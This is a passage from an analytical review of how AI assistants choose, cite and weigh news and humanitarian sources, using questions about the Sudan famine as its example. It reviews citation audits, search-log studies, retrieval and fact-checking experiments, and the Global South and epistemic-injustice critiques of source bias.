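Carragher and Carley found that, on a mostly American set of English questions, AI systems did not cite state-controlled outlets more than the outlets' readership would predict. They then studied the same real conversations that Yang used, in which 40% of the prompts are in languages other than English. When users asked in their own country's language, 16.7% of citations to that country's outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0% when the question was in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference.

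State-controlled outlets received almost exactly the share of AI citations that their readership would predict (1.01 times), while commercial outlets of similar size received only 0.61 times theirs. The paper describes this as a preference for state media, but the gap comes from AI systems citing commercial outlets so little. This might be because commercial publishers have more reason to charge for access or block crawlers, but nobody tested this. The result rests on 2,961 citations in 16 countries, and a separate test that gave each country equal weight found no significant effect. Carragher and Carley treat their AI findings as hypotheses.

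### Humanitarian questions about Africa

The audit closest to the question about Sudan is the African Humanitarian AI Citation Index by the analyst Hezron Ochiel, described in *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* (African Arguments, August 2026). Ochiel asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity about conflict, hunger, displacement and similar subjects in ten African countries, and was able to verify 1,083 citations. Only 5.5% were to organisations based in the country concerned, while 68.8% were to UN agencies or other multilateral bodies. UNICEF was cited most often, followed by the refugee agency UNHCR.

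That 5.5% is 60 citations, 31 of them to Kenyan sources. Among 100 citations about the Democratic Republic of the Congo, none was to a Congolese organisation, and Ochiel found none to a Sudanese organisation in the answers about Sudan.

This is one analyst's index, and the article does not name the model versions. Ochiel could recover only part of the citations for some products, but the ChatGPT record was complete for all 90 questions and showed similar figures, 7.2% local and 70.9% multilateral. All the questions were in English, which matters most for countries such as the Congo, where people publish mainly in French.

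The right share of local sources is hard to judge. UN agencies are the natural source for malnutrition figures but not for every question, and Ochiel acknowledges that the study cannot show how many suitable local sources existed for each question. Specialists on each country could settle this by listing the best available documents in any language, and an auditor could then count how many of them the assistants cite. "Local" would also need a careful definition, because many international organisations have regional offices in Nairobi. Ochiel mentions these offices as a possible reason for Kenya's better result.

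iAfrica's November follow-up, *When AI Cites Local Sources on African Crises, Who Else Gets Cited?* (2026), reports that 28 of the 33 answers citing a local organisation also cited a UN body. Local organisations were thus seldom an answer's only kind of source. But more than two thirds of all citations went to multilateral bodies, so most answers would cite one whether or not they cited a local organisation. The overlap is therefore not evidence that models cite a local source only when a UN body confirms it.

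### Six possible causes

Suppose that an assistant answers the question about Sudan with links to UNICEF and the World Food Programme alone. The cause could lie at any of these points:

1. The model may answer partly or wholly from memory, without searching.
2. The model writes its own search query, and an English query, or one that includes "UNICEF", will bring back different pages from an Arabic one.
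3. The search engine may not have indexed Sudanese sites, or may rank them low.
4. Publishers may have blocked the engine's crawler, or may have a licensing deal with the AI company.
5. Sudanese organisations may have put little about the subject online.
6. The model may have received Sudanese pages and chosen not to cite them.

Yang, Ochiel, Carragher and Carley, and Zhang and colleagues could not tell these apart in their separate studies because they recorded only the final citations. Kerche and colleagues also recorded the retrieved pages for three of their four models and varied the user's language and location separately, but they could not see the queries the models wrote.

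*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the causes because its logs cover the whole process: the user's prompt, the model's search queries, the pages returned and the pages cited in the answer. The logs come from 613 people who donated their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek. The team also sent the same 1,000 prompts to a 2026 model from each of the four companies.

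Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web on 825 of those 1,000 prompts, and GPT-5.3 on only 140. The system prompt explains part of such differences. When the researchers gave o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634, still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3. When a model does not search, its choice of sources and explanations depends on its training alone.

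The models rewrote long prompts as several rounds of short queries, each round more specific about dates, places and names. Most of the query words came from the conversation or from pages already found. A small share came from the model's own memory, and that share grew with each round. If a model's first search about Sudan returns a UN report, its next query may well repeat the report's terms and return more UN reports. The logs are mostly in English, so Amani and colleagues could not test the effect of the query's language.

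Other studies vary the language of the user's question, which can differ from the language of the search query because a model can turn an Arabic question into an English query. Yang reports that, in a 2025 study, Brantner and others asked Microsoft's Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 election in five languages and found that it relied heavily on British and American sources in all of them. This contrasts with Carragher and Carley's Russian and Chinese results. Copilot might have searched in English each time, but confirming that would require seeing its queries.

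The logs show the starkest differences in the results that each model's search engine returned. Reddit and YouTube were the most common sites in the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but were absent from Claude's. The Chinese social network Xiaohongshu was prominent in DeepSeek's results and absent from the other models'. Ten sites supplied 21% of the results that ChatGPT received and 32% of Grok's. A model can hardly cite a site that its search engine never returns, so some of a model's apparent preference for certain sources must come from the engine. Yang's data support this less directly. Models from the same company cited very similar news outlets (similarities of 0.82 to 0.99, where 1 is identical), while models from different companies cited much less similar ones (0.11 to 0.58). But models from the same company share training as well as a search engine, so training could also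 explain the similarity.

**Blocks and deals.** None of these studies isolates the effect of licensing deals or crawler blocks, though it would be simple in principle to compare a publisher's citations before and after either one. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) counts about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026, and lists the *Financial Times*, *Le Monde*, Reddit, Axel Springer and News Corp among OpenAI's partners. If deals affect citations, they do so unevenly. The *Financial Times* was the third most cited outlet in OpenAI's answers in Yang's data, with 7.0% of news citations, but was outside the top 20 for Google and Perplexity, which may reflect its deal with OpenAI. News Corp's *Wall Street Journal*, however, is missing from OpenAI's top 20 despite a deal reportedly worth more than $250 million, and Perplexity's models cited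 Axel Springer's *Business Insider* more than OpenAI's did. Reddit was also prominent in the results of Grok and DeepSeek. The effect of blocking is equally hard to assess from outside, because a publisher can block the crawlers that collect training text and still admit those that serve search.

In Latin America, countries with more registered websites had a higher share of domestic news in every system, including the ordinary search engines, which suggests that the supply of local material matters. Supply is probably not the only limit. Kerche and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 63% of the stories on the front page of Google News in Colombia, and 89% in Brazil, came from domestic outlets. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) covers six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found fewer citations and lower accuracy in Hindi. It attributes this to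 retrieval not finding enough relevant content. Hindi has a large online press, so the cause may be the index or the query rather than a lack of pages.

Models do not cite most of the pages their searches return. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT cited 13% of the returned pages, Claude 20%, DeepSeek 34% and Grok 2%. The cited pages came from more popular sites than the returned pages did. This fits the controlled tests, in which models favoured prominent sources when the content was held fixed. It is weaker evidence of that preference than the tests are, because a page on a popular site may also have answered the question better.

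### Sources that inform an answer without a link

Even a complete list of citations leaves out some of the sources behind an answer. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and checked each one against the pages the model had retrieved. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the model had retrieved but not cited. This does not prove that the model took the claims from those pages, since they could also have come from its training. But if an answer drew on a Sudanese newspaper's reporting and cited only the UN agency that repeated it, an audit of citations would count the newspaper as absent.

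Researchers need the logs to detect this. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) calls on companies to publish a standard record of every retrieval step. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) extracts such records from ChatGPT's web traffic for four versions, 5.2 to 5.5, and separates the pages a search returned from those the answer cited. European law may soon give researchers more data. In August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and Kerche and colleagues point out that approved researchers can now request OpenAI's data on risks to media pluralism.

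## What retrieval and fact-checking can and cannot correct

Assistants that search the web and check their drafts depend less on what they remember from training. Several experiments contradict the claim that retrieval and verification never correct a model's default judgements. But some steps do leave those judgements uncorrected, because the same model writes the search query, picks the pages, weighs them and often runs the final check.

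### From the query to the final check

To look up the question about Sudan, the model first has to turn it into a search query, such as "Sudan famine causes" or "Sudan aid blockade", in English or in Arabic. The user didn't specify a query, so the model chooses one by default, and that choice limits what it can find. Li, Haider and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval systems favoured documents in the language of the query, or in languages with a lot of text. In *AfrIFact*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval and fact-checking on more than 18,000 claims in English and ten African languages, including Hausa and Amharic. Even the best embedding models they tried, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can match them by meaning, were poor at finding a relevant document in another language.

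The model then selects a few of the retrieved pages. In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to verify claims from a set of 15,992 in five languages. Web access produced the largest gains in accuracy, but the models consistently chose different sources from the ones that raters converge on in Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X. Selection is therefore a matter of judgement, though the difference doesn't make the models' choices worse, since the raters have habits of their own.

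Small outlets are at a disadvantage here. *MEDIAREF* (2026), a project on background checks of news outlets, found that models wrote vague or useless descriptions when they could find no information about an outlet. It suggests that such outlets may be too obscure to attract outside scrutiny but still trustworthy on local issues. A Sudanese paper that no rating company has reviewed would probably get a similarly poor description.

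If the pages disagree, the model has to weigh them, so its trust in each source directly affects the answer. Even if they agree, it has to write a summary. Every page might accept that fighting, blocked aid, drought and funding cuts all contribute to the hunger. Unless one of them ranks the causes, the model has to decide which to put first and whom to quote, and more searching may not settle either question.

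Claim checking comes last and catches real errors. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. But a checker that tests each sentence can't detect what the answer leaves out, so an answer that quotes only ministers and UN agencies will pass if the quotes are correct.

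Fact-checking can also miss a conclusion that several true statements suggest but don't prove. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gave 14 models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families truthful posts chosen to hint at an unproven rumour. In one case, the posts placed a police officer near the start of an attack and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, which no post established. Twelve of the 14 models accepted such rumours more than 65% of the time. Ordinary search results should mislead less often, because nobody has arranged them to do so. Still, an answer that puts "the rains failed" next to "two in five people face crisis levels of hunger" can lead readers to infer that one caused the other, and checking each statement separately would find no error.

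Hu and colleagues got better results with a different kind of check, which tested whether any single post directly supported the conclusion. Giving the result to four models raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. Fact-checking can therefore help correct conclusions if designers make the checker examine them.

### When two reports conflict

Suppose an aid agency reports that a food convoy reached a town in Darfur, and a residents' committee says that it never arrived. The model treats the agency as 90% reliable and the committee as 60% reliable. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the two sources make their errors independently, the odds that the agency is right are

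(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6) = 6

or 6 to 1, which is a probability of about 86%. The top line is the chance that the agency is right and the committee wrong, and the bottom line is the chance of the reverse.

Now suppose that the two are in fact equally reliable, at 75% each. The odds become

(0.75 × 0.25) / (0.25 × 0.75) = 1

so the right answer is 50%, whatever their shared reliability. The model is 36 points too confident in the agency. A checker that compares the draft with the two reports will find that the model quoted both accurately, so it will report no error. To find the mistake, it would need evidence about how often each source has been right about convoys, and for the committee nobody may have collected any.

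More searching can help, but slowly. The agency's report alone gives odds of 9 to 1, and each independent report against it from a source that the model rates at 60% multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. After n such reports the odds are

9 × (2/3)ⁿ

which is 1.2 after five reports and 0.8 after six. It therefore takes six residents to change the model's mind. If everyone involved were really 75% reliable, two residents would be enough to make the odds 3 to 1 against the agency. In this calculation the default doesn't block the evidence, but it triples the amount of evidence needed. Real models are less orderly than this, and a single report that appears twice can sway them almost as much as a second witness.

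### Retrieved documents do move answers

Li, Haider and colleagues used their collection of state media to test whether changing the documents a model receives can shift its default conclusions. They asked four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B) 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, written in English and in the languages of the countries that claim them. They varied the articles given to the models in two ways. The articles came either from state media's English pages, which mostly address foreigners, or from pages in other languages, which mostly address a domestic audience. They also came either from one country's outlets, matched to the language of the question, or from the outlets of all the claimants.

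Retrieving one country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claims, and the English-language articles had the stronger effect. With English-language articles from a single country, Llama and Command-R agreed with Wikipedia more than twice as often when the question was in the language of the country that controls the territory as when it was in a rival's language.

The experiment tested state media in 16 combinations of four models, two kinds of article and two ways of pooling them. Compared with no retrieval, state media lowered the English answers' agreement with Wikipedia in eight combinations, raised it in two and made little difference in six. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised agreement in seven of eight combinations, as expected when answers are scored against Wikipedia. Some of these territories have no settled owner, so a lower score is not always an error. Pooling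 the claimants' articles made the answers more consistent across languages but also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. The experiment is good evidence that retrieved documents can override what a model would have answered from memory. Li, Haider and colleagues have not yet repeated it on newer models.

Models can also follow bad evidence too readily. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) collected good evidence on 190 claims in each of four languages, then damaged it in several ways. Misleading edits cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in English from 80% to 17%. A firm default in favour of well-known facts would have protected the model from these edits.

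### Chatbots against foreign propaganda

NPR's test is closer to everyday use. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they asked six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) all 30 questions, and also entered them into four search engines.

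*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time and failed to challenge them at all in 12 of 180 answers. Search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages, where every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The 62 AI summaries above search results did worse than both, though they still debunked most of the stories. Google's summaries were mostly right, while Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and mostly failed.

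Whether chatbots beat search pages depends on how one counts muddled answers. If three quarters of the 180 chatbot answers were debunkings and 12 were complete failures, about 30 were something in between. One of the misleading answers came from Meta AI, which was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It wrongly attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point* (the source was a video impersonating the magazine) and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Search pages had no such middle category, because a page with one false link and one accurate link counted as a success. If muddled answers count as failures, the chatbots failed about 25% of the time and the search pages 15%.

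The test can't show how much searching helped, because NPR did not also ask the chatbots the same questions with search turned off. The stories also came from governments whose media the chatbots may already treat as unreliable. ChatGPT's answer about a petition against Taiwan's president, for example, included a warning that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. The chatbots' defaults and the evidence they found therefore probably supported the same conclusions. A harder test of whether search can correct a default would use a falsehood from a source the models treat as reliable, such as a mistaken figure from a UN agency.

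NewsGuard had also already written a fact-check of every story. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of the false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the rest. Retrieval works best when someone has already checked the claim and the search can find the result. It can also work across languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that chatbots had found him a debunking that existed only in Turkish.

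### Accuracy by region and language

Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, compared regions directly. They used 600 statements from 2017 to 2023, 100 from each of six regions and half of them true. Three models judged each statement as true, false or unclear under three conditions: with nothing but the statement, with the ability to look things up on Wikipedia, and with the article that settled the matter. The table gives accuracy for the Global North (here North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific) and then for the Global South (Africa, Latin America and the Middle East):

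| Model | Statement only | With Wikipedia | With the right article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.7% / 55.3% | 42.3% / 23.3% | 99.7% / 97.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% / 77.7% | 63.0% / 34.0% | 99.0% / 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% / 75.3% | 88.3% / 72.0% | 99.7% / 98.3% |

Coelho and colleagues conclude that Wikipedia access widened the gap between regions. The average gap grew from about 16 points to 21, but nearly all of the increase comes from Claude, whose gap rose from 14 points to 29. GPT-4o's gap hardly changed.

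The paper also describes two of the models as doing worse with Wikipedia than random guessing, which is misleading. The scoring counted "unclear" as wrong, and GPT-4o gave that verdict on 396 of the 600 statements when it used Wikipedia. Its definite verdicts were right 97% of the time with Wikipedia and 94% without it. Claude's were right 92% of the time either way. Using Wikipedia made these models answer "unclear" more often, but their definite verdicts were no less accurate. "Unclear" may even be the right verdict, because an encyclopedia seldom covers a particular rumour from Kenya or Peru.

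The last column shows that the regional gap almost disappears when a model has the right document. This was an easy condition, since for false statements the document was the fact-check itself, including the verdict. The result still suggests that much of the gap comes from models lacking the relevant information and failing to retrieve it, more than from their rejecting sources from poorer countries.

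*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, tested nine older models without retrieval, from Llama 2 to o1-preview, on 5,000 claims in 47 languages. The performance gaps were largest for claims in languages other than English and claims from the Global South. The smaller models were also overconfident. The smallest Llama 2 gave a definite verdict on up to 88% of claims, but only about 60% of those verdicts were correct. GPT-4o's verdicts were correct up to 89% of the time, but it often declined to give one. Organisations with little money tend to use smaller models, so their fact-checking may be less accurate and more confident.

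In both of these studies the claims differed from place to place, so some regions may have had harder ones. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing eight open models on the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random true claim above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Every model scored highest in English, by 0.046 on average. The smallest model, Llama 3B, scored 0.857 in English but barely beat guessing in Arabic, at 0.523.

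The model's internal state contained more information about the Arabic claims than its answers reflected. A simple classifier that read that state scored 0.871 on those claims. Across all the models and languages, Ahmad and colleagues attribute slightly more than half of the gap to missing knowledge and the rest to a failure to use stored knowledge in answers. Retrieval could supply missing knowledge, but it is less clear that it would help a model use what it already has.

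The evidence on retrieval outside English is mixed. *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu* (2025) got its best results in both languages with retrieval, although Telugu has far less text online. But Shah found that damaged evidence hurt accuracy more in languages with less training text. Translating Greek and Romanian claims into English recovered much but not all of that loss. Azime and colleagues found that models were weak at fact-checking in African languages, but improved when given worked examples or trained for the task.

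Existing fact-checks are also unevenly spread across languages, though not in the same way as web text. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) analysed 214,646 professional fact-checks from 2019 to 2024. English accounted for 31.6% of them and Arabic came second with 13.7%, ahead of Spanish, whereas Arabic ranks much lower in web crawls. French was not among the nine largest languages, so it had at most 2.7%, which makes claims about the Congo harder to check. A fact-check is also useful only if it is matched to the right claim. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) tested this matching in 20 languages, and performance often dropped outside English.

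### Does the checker repeat the writer's mistakes?

Some systems have a second model check the first one's claims. If the second model errs on one claim in ten, and its errors have nothing to do with the first model's, it will let through about one in ten of the first model's mistakes. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, the second will let through many more.

Different models do tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Part of this overlap must come from the questions, because some wrong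 options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Whatever the cause, when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, this method counted shared wrong answers as correct and so overrated models weaker than the marker.

Models from autumn 2026 still show this pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared several programs that grade essays, chatbot replies and similar texts. Two were "decision models", which return probabilities instead of written reasoning. The others were the language models GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the mistakes that the first decision model made most confidently, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the second, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The companies'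 more expensive models repeated the mistakes too. These rates may not carry over to claims about Sudan, because "mistake" means disagreement with human graders, and grading an essay differs from checking a fact.

However, Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a fact-checking platform's own study, found that five leading models disagreed on 63% of 1,000 user-submitted claims. Some of these disagreements may have been small, since the models rated claims on a five-point scale and a split between the two lowest ratings would count. Even so, a second model will sometimes raise an objection that the first would not. But models that disagree on hard cases may still make the same errors on others.

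Adding more reviewers may not help much either. When Hu and colleagues took a majority vote of five runs, or had a judge model review the five reports alongside the original posts, the systems still accepted more than half of the unsupported rumours. Shah found that as the evidence got worse, a judge model's scores for reasoning quality fell more slowly than accuracy did, so a developer who watched only those scores would underestimate the damage.

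### Which defaults survive a search

Retrieval most clearly changes a model's answers to factual questions, if someone has published a clear answer and the search finds it. For example, a single search can supply this year's hunger figures for Sudan. Retrieval can also change a model's conclusions if the documents favour one side, as the territorial disputes show.

Retrieval probably doesn't change judgements that no page can settle, such as how much more to trust an aid agency than a residents' committee, which of four real causes to put first, and whether to quote anyone from Sudan. The sceptic's case is strong here, but it rests mostly on reasoning about the steps, since none of these experiments compared an assistant's explanations or choice of voices with search on and off. Retrieval also has no effect on questions the model answers from memory, which may include why some countries are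 poor.

In other cases, the search index replaces one default with another. The model's answer about Darfur depends less on its training corpus and more on which pages the index holds and ranks highly. For African crises, the citation audits suggest that these are mostly pages from UN agencies. The new default can also be worse than the old one. State media is usually free to read and plentiful in English, so if independent newspapers charge for access, a model that searches could end up closer to the government's account than one that answers from memory.

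## The Global South critique and the objections to it

Some scholars see the shortage of African, Asian and Latin American text as a legacy of colonial rule, not just a gap for developers to fill with more data. They argue that language models now present the resulting view of the world as neutral. Most of them use the term "Global South", a loose name for the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia.

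### The argument, premise by premise

The Global South critique begins with who was able to publish online. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) compare Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but little text on the platforms that supply training data, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers but a great deal of text on them. They blame this gap on colonial powers, which ranked local languages as inferior, and on the institutions that later built keyboards, spell-checkers and search engines mainly for Western languages. They object to the term "low-resource language" because it makes a lack of investment sound like a property of the language.

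They tried to measure the gap for all 7,613 living languages. A language's vitality score combines its number of first-language speakers with a rating of how securely it passes from parents to children. Its digitality score combines its presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, Hugging Face and an archive of language materials. With both scores on a common scale,

representation = digitality − vitality

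so a negative result means that a language has less presence online than its strength offline would suggest. About 2,000 languages combined high vitality with low digitality, and Khanna and Li call these "Invisible Giants".

The name overstates the size of these languages. The abstract describes them as having millions of speakers, but a language only had to score above a cut-off. Most of the world's languages are small, so one with far fewer than a million speakers could qualify. The cut-off is also unclear. The paper gives it as the median, which at most half the languages can exceed, yet the reported shares put about 60% above it for vitality. The map shows underrepresented languages in much of Africa and in parts of Asia and Oceania, as the colonial explanation predicts, but poverty, low literacy and schooling in another language could produce a similar map. Colonial rule may have contributed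 to all of these, though the map doesn't measure how much.

The argument's next premise is that models treat the text they happen to be trained on as general knowledge. Zaman and Garimella (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They took the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which people described themselves, and asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, to infer each person's country. The model did well overall but misidentified about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often as American or British. Its explanations treated technical skill as a sign of a Westerner and fluent English as a sign of an American. "American" may be a sensible guess about an unknown writer if most fluent English text online is American, but the guess is wrong mainly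 for people outside that majority, which is what the critics mean by a default.

Other ways of knowing then become exceptions or raw material. *Insidious by Design*, by two academics at South African universities, takes this idea from the scholar Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, who describes an old division of labour in which Africans supplied data, which institutions in Europe and North America turned into theory. The four assistants' stories use South African names and townships, but on this reading their ideas of ambition and progress are imported. The assistants' answers about development also left out Julius Nyerere's ujamaa (a village-based African socialism), Claude Ake's criticism of the economic reforms that lenders required of African governments, and the African Union's own plan, Agenda 2063. The paper objects that models treat these as special topics for users who ask about them, rather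 than as part of an ordinary answer about how African countries could develop.

Measurements can test each of these premises. To argue that the result is also unjust, most of the critics turn to Miranda Fricker.

### Testimonial and hermeneutical injustice

A speaker suffers testimonial injustice when a hearer gives them too little credibility because of a prejudice. Fricker's (2007) main example in *Testimonial Injustice* is the trial of Tom Robinson, a Black man accused of rape by a white family in 1930s Alabama, in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The jurors hear that the attacker led with the left hand and that Robinson's left arm is disabled, but they still can't bring themselves to believe him. Fricker calls this injustice systematic because the same prejudice follows Robinson into every other part of his life. Authors also suffer an injustice when a journal rejects their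 work out of prejudice against their research method, but that injustice is only incidental.

Hermeneutical injustice happens when people can't make sense of an experience, or can't get others to understand it, because their group had too little part in forming the concepts that everyone shares. Fricker (2017), in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, stresses that a listener can try in earnest to understand and still fail. For example, displaced families in Darfur might have one word for hunger after a failed harvest and another for hunger that armed men impose. An assistant that translates both as "food insecurity" loses that distinction, even if it treats the families' accounts as credible.

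The missing theory of underdevelopment is harder to classify. Leaving it out doesn't involve disbelieving Walter Rodney, and the concept has been in print since 1972, so neither definition fits well. The philosopher David Coady's category of distributive epistemic injustice, which Fricker accepts, fits better. It covers cases where someone gets less than their fair share of a good such as education or expert information. In that case, the omission would wrong the student who never hears of Rodney more than Rodney himself.

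Fricker's account needs one adjustment before it applies to a model that weighs sources. Fricker denies that a single case of giving someone too much credibility is a testimonial injustice to anyone, because believing one person doesn't normally leave less belief for another. But Fricker also describes Robinson's trial as a zero-sum contest between his word and his accuser's. An assistant faces the same kind of contest when an aid agency and a residents' committee disagree about whether a food convoy arrived, and overrating the agency harms the committee as much as underrating the committee does.

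### From colonial history to language models

*Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) brought the concept of coloniality, the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, into the critique. Two of the three authors were at DeepMind at the time. The paper applies the concept to oppression by automated decisions, to exploitation of workers and test populations, and to rules on AI that rich countries write for everyone. One of its cases is the poorly paid work of labelling data, much of which companies send to former colonies. Post-training depends on similar work.

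They also distinguish three views of what decolonising knowledge would involve, which would lead to quite different answers about poverty. On the decentring view, an assistant would stop treating Western development economics as the standard and might start from Nyerere or Rodney. On the additive view, to which few economists would object, it would keep GDP and life expectancy and put the African theories beside them. On the engagement view, its answer would also address who chose those measures and whose interests they serve. Much of the dispute over whether models are "colonial" depends on which view a critic has in mind.

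In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Birhane (2020) argues that corporations now play the role colonial governments once did. Birhane objects to companies that talk of "mining" a "data rich continent" because this treats people as raw material. One example is Facebook, which announced in 2016 that it would map most of Africa's population from satellite images. In Birhane's view, Facebook thereby made itself an authority on what counts as knowledge of the continent. Birhane rejects this business model but explicitly does not reject AI, or even Western AI, and praises a program that the Kenyan researcher Wayua and her team developed to detect disease in cassava plants.

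Both works are conceptual and appeared more than two years before ChatGPT. Their cases concern areas such as credit scoring, surveillance and welfare. They offer a way to interpret imbalances in language models, but no evidence that they exist.

Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, closed some of that distance by describing four forms of injustice, each with a case:

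- **Amplified testimonial injustice:** a model repeats prejudices from its training text. In January 2023 NewsGuard asked ChatGPT for 100 pieces of misinformation, and it supplied 80, including a denial of abuses in Uyghur internment camps.
- **Manipulative testimonial injustice:** people use a model to fabricate material that discredits a group, as when users of 4chan made racist images with Microsoft's image generator.
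- **Hermeneutical ignorance:** a model misrepresents experiences that it lacks the concepts to interpret. Midjourney, another image generator, gave Native Americans and Japanese warriors the same broad American grin.
- **Hermeneutical access injustice:** people get worse information because of who they are or which language they use. GPT-3.5 gave different death tolls for the same airstrikes in different languages.

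The cases are not equally good evidence of a model's defaults. NewsGuard requested the falsehoods, so its test measured how readily the model obeyed, not what it would say by default. The grinning warriors were posing for a time traveller's group selfies, in which people often grin. The airstrikes are the best evidence, because the user only asked how many people had died. For strikes on alleged members of the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, the model gave a lower average toll in Turkish than in Kurmanji, the main Kurdish language of Turkey. For Israeli strikes, it gave a lower toll in Hebrew than in Arabic. However, Kazenwadel and Steinert ran this experiment in 2023 on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date.

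*Insidious by Design* is mainly a case report and describes itself as exploratory. The models wrote about family sacrifice for the Black characters and personal plans for the white ones, which the paper interprets as a Western individualist's picture of African communal life. But if the models had given Nompilo a solitary career plan, a critic could have used the same theory to call that Western individualism. A larger sample would not solve this problem. Researchers would have to define a fair set of stories in advance for the results to count for or against the theory. The study also attributes the absence of African theorists from the models' answers to their rarity in the training text, but it didn't search any training text, and post-training could have narrowed the answers instead.

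### Could the skew be deserved?

A model that prefers UN agencies as sources on malnutrition may simply have learned who measures malnutrition well. This would be consistent with Fricker's account, in which a hearer's duty is to match credibility to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth, and even generalisations about types of speaker can properly help. Fricker also warns against reducing truth to power, because if knowledge were only what the powerful recognise as knowledge, nobody could be wrongly denied it. A critic who relies on this account therefore has to show that particular sources deserve more trust than they get, and can't hold that every version of events in Sudan is equally good.

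In numbers,

credibility deficit = credibility the evidence supports − credibility given

*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) redescribes many kinds of epistemic injustice in this way, as a shortfall of the actual from the ideal. In the convoy example, the residents' committee is 75% reliable but the model rates it at 60%, so the deficit is 15 percentage points. If the committee were only 60% reliable, there would be no deficit, however rarely anyone quoted it.

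The critics' best reply is that building a track record costs money, and a committee in a displacement camp seldom has one that outsiders can check. A model may then rate the committee low for lack of evidence, even if nothing shows that the committee has made mistakes.

A source that is reliable in one place may also be unreliable in another. Birhane cites a study which found that mammograms, a success in rich countries, are not an effective way to reduce breast cancer deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients tend to be younger, cancers are more advanced at diagnosis and treatment is scarce. An assistant that passed on the standard Western advice to a clinic there would give poor guidance even though its sources were excellent. Sometimes institutions are also wrong. Kay and colleagues give the example of the American city of Flint, whose residents reported foul, discoloured water after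 a change of supply in the 2010s. The authorities dismissed them until academic tests found high levels of lead.

None of this shows that models underrate Sudanese sources in general. A fair test would take past claims by local and international bodies that later evidence confirmed or refuted, and compare how often each body was right with how much weight a model gives it. The critics report no such test. The burden of proof seems to fall on them for facts that specialists measure, but less so for what happened at a particular roadblock. The reliability of sources has little to do with whether an answer about poverty mentions Nyerere.

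### Countries with little in common

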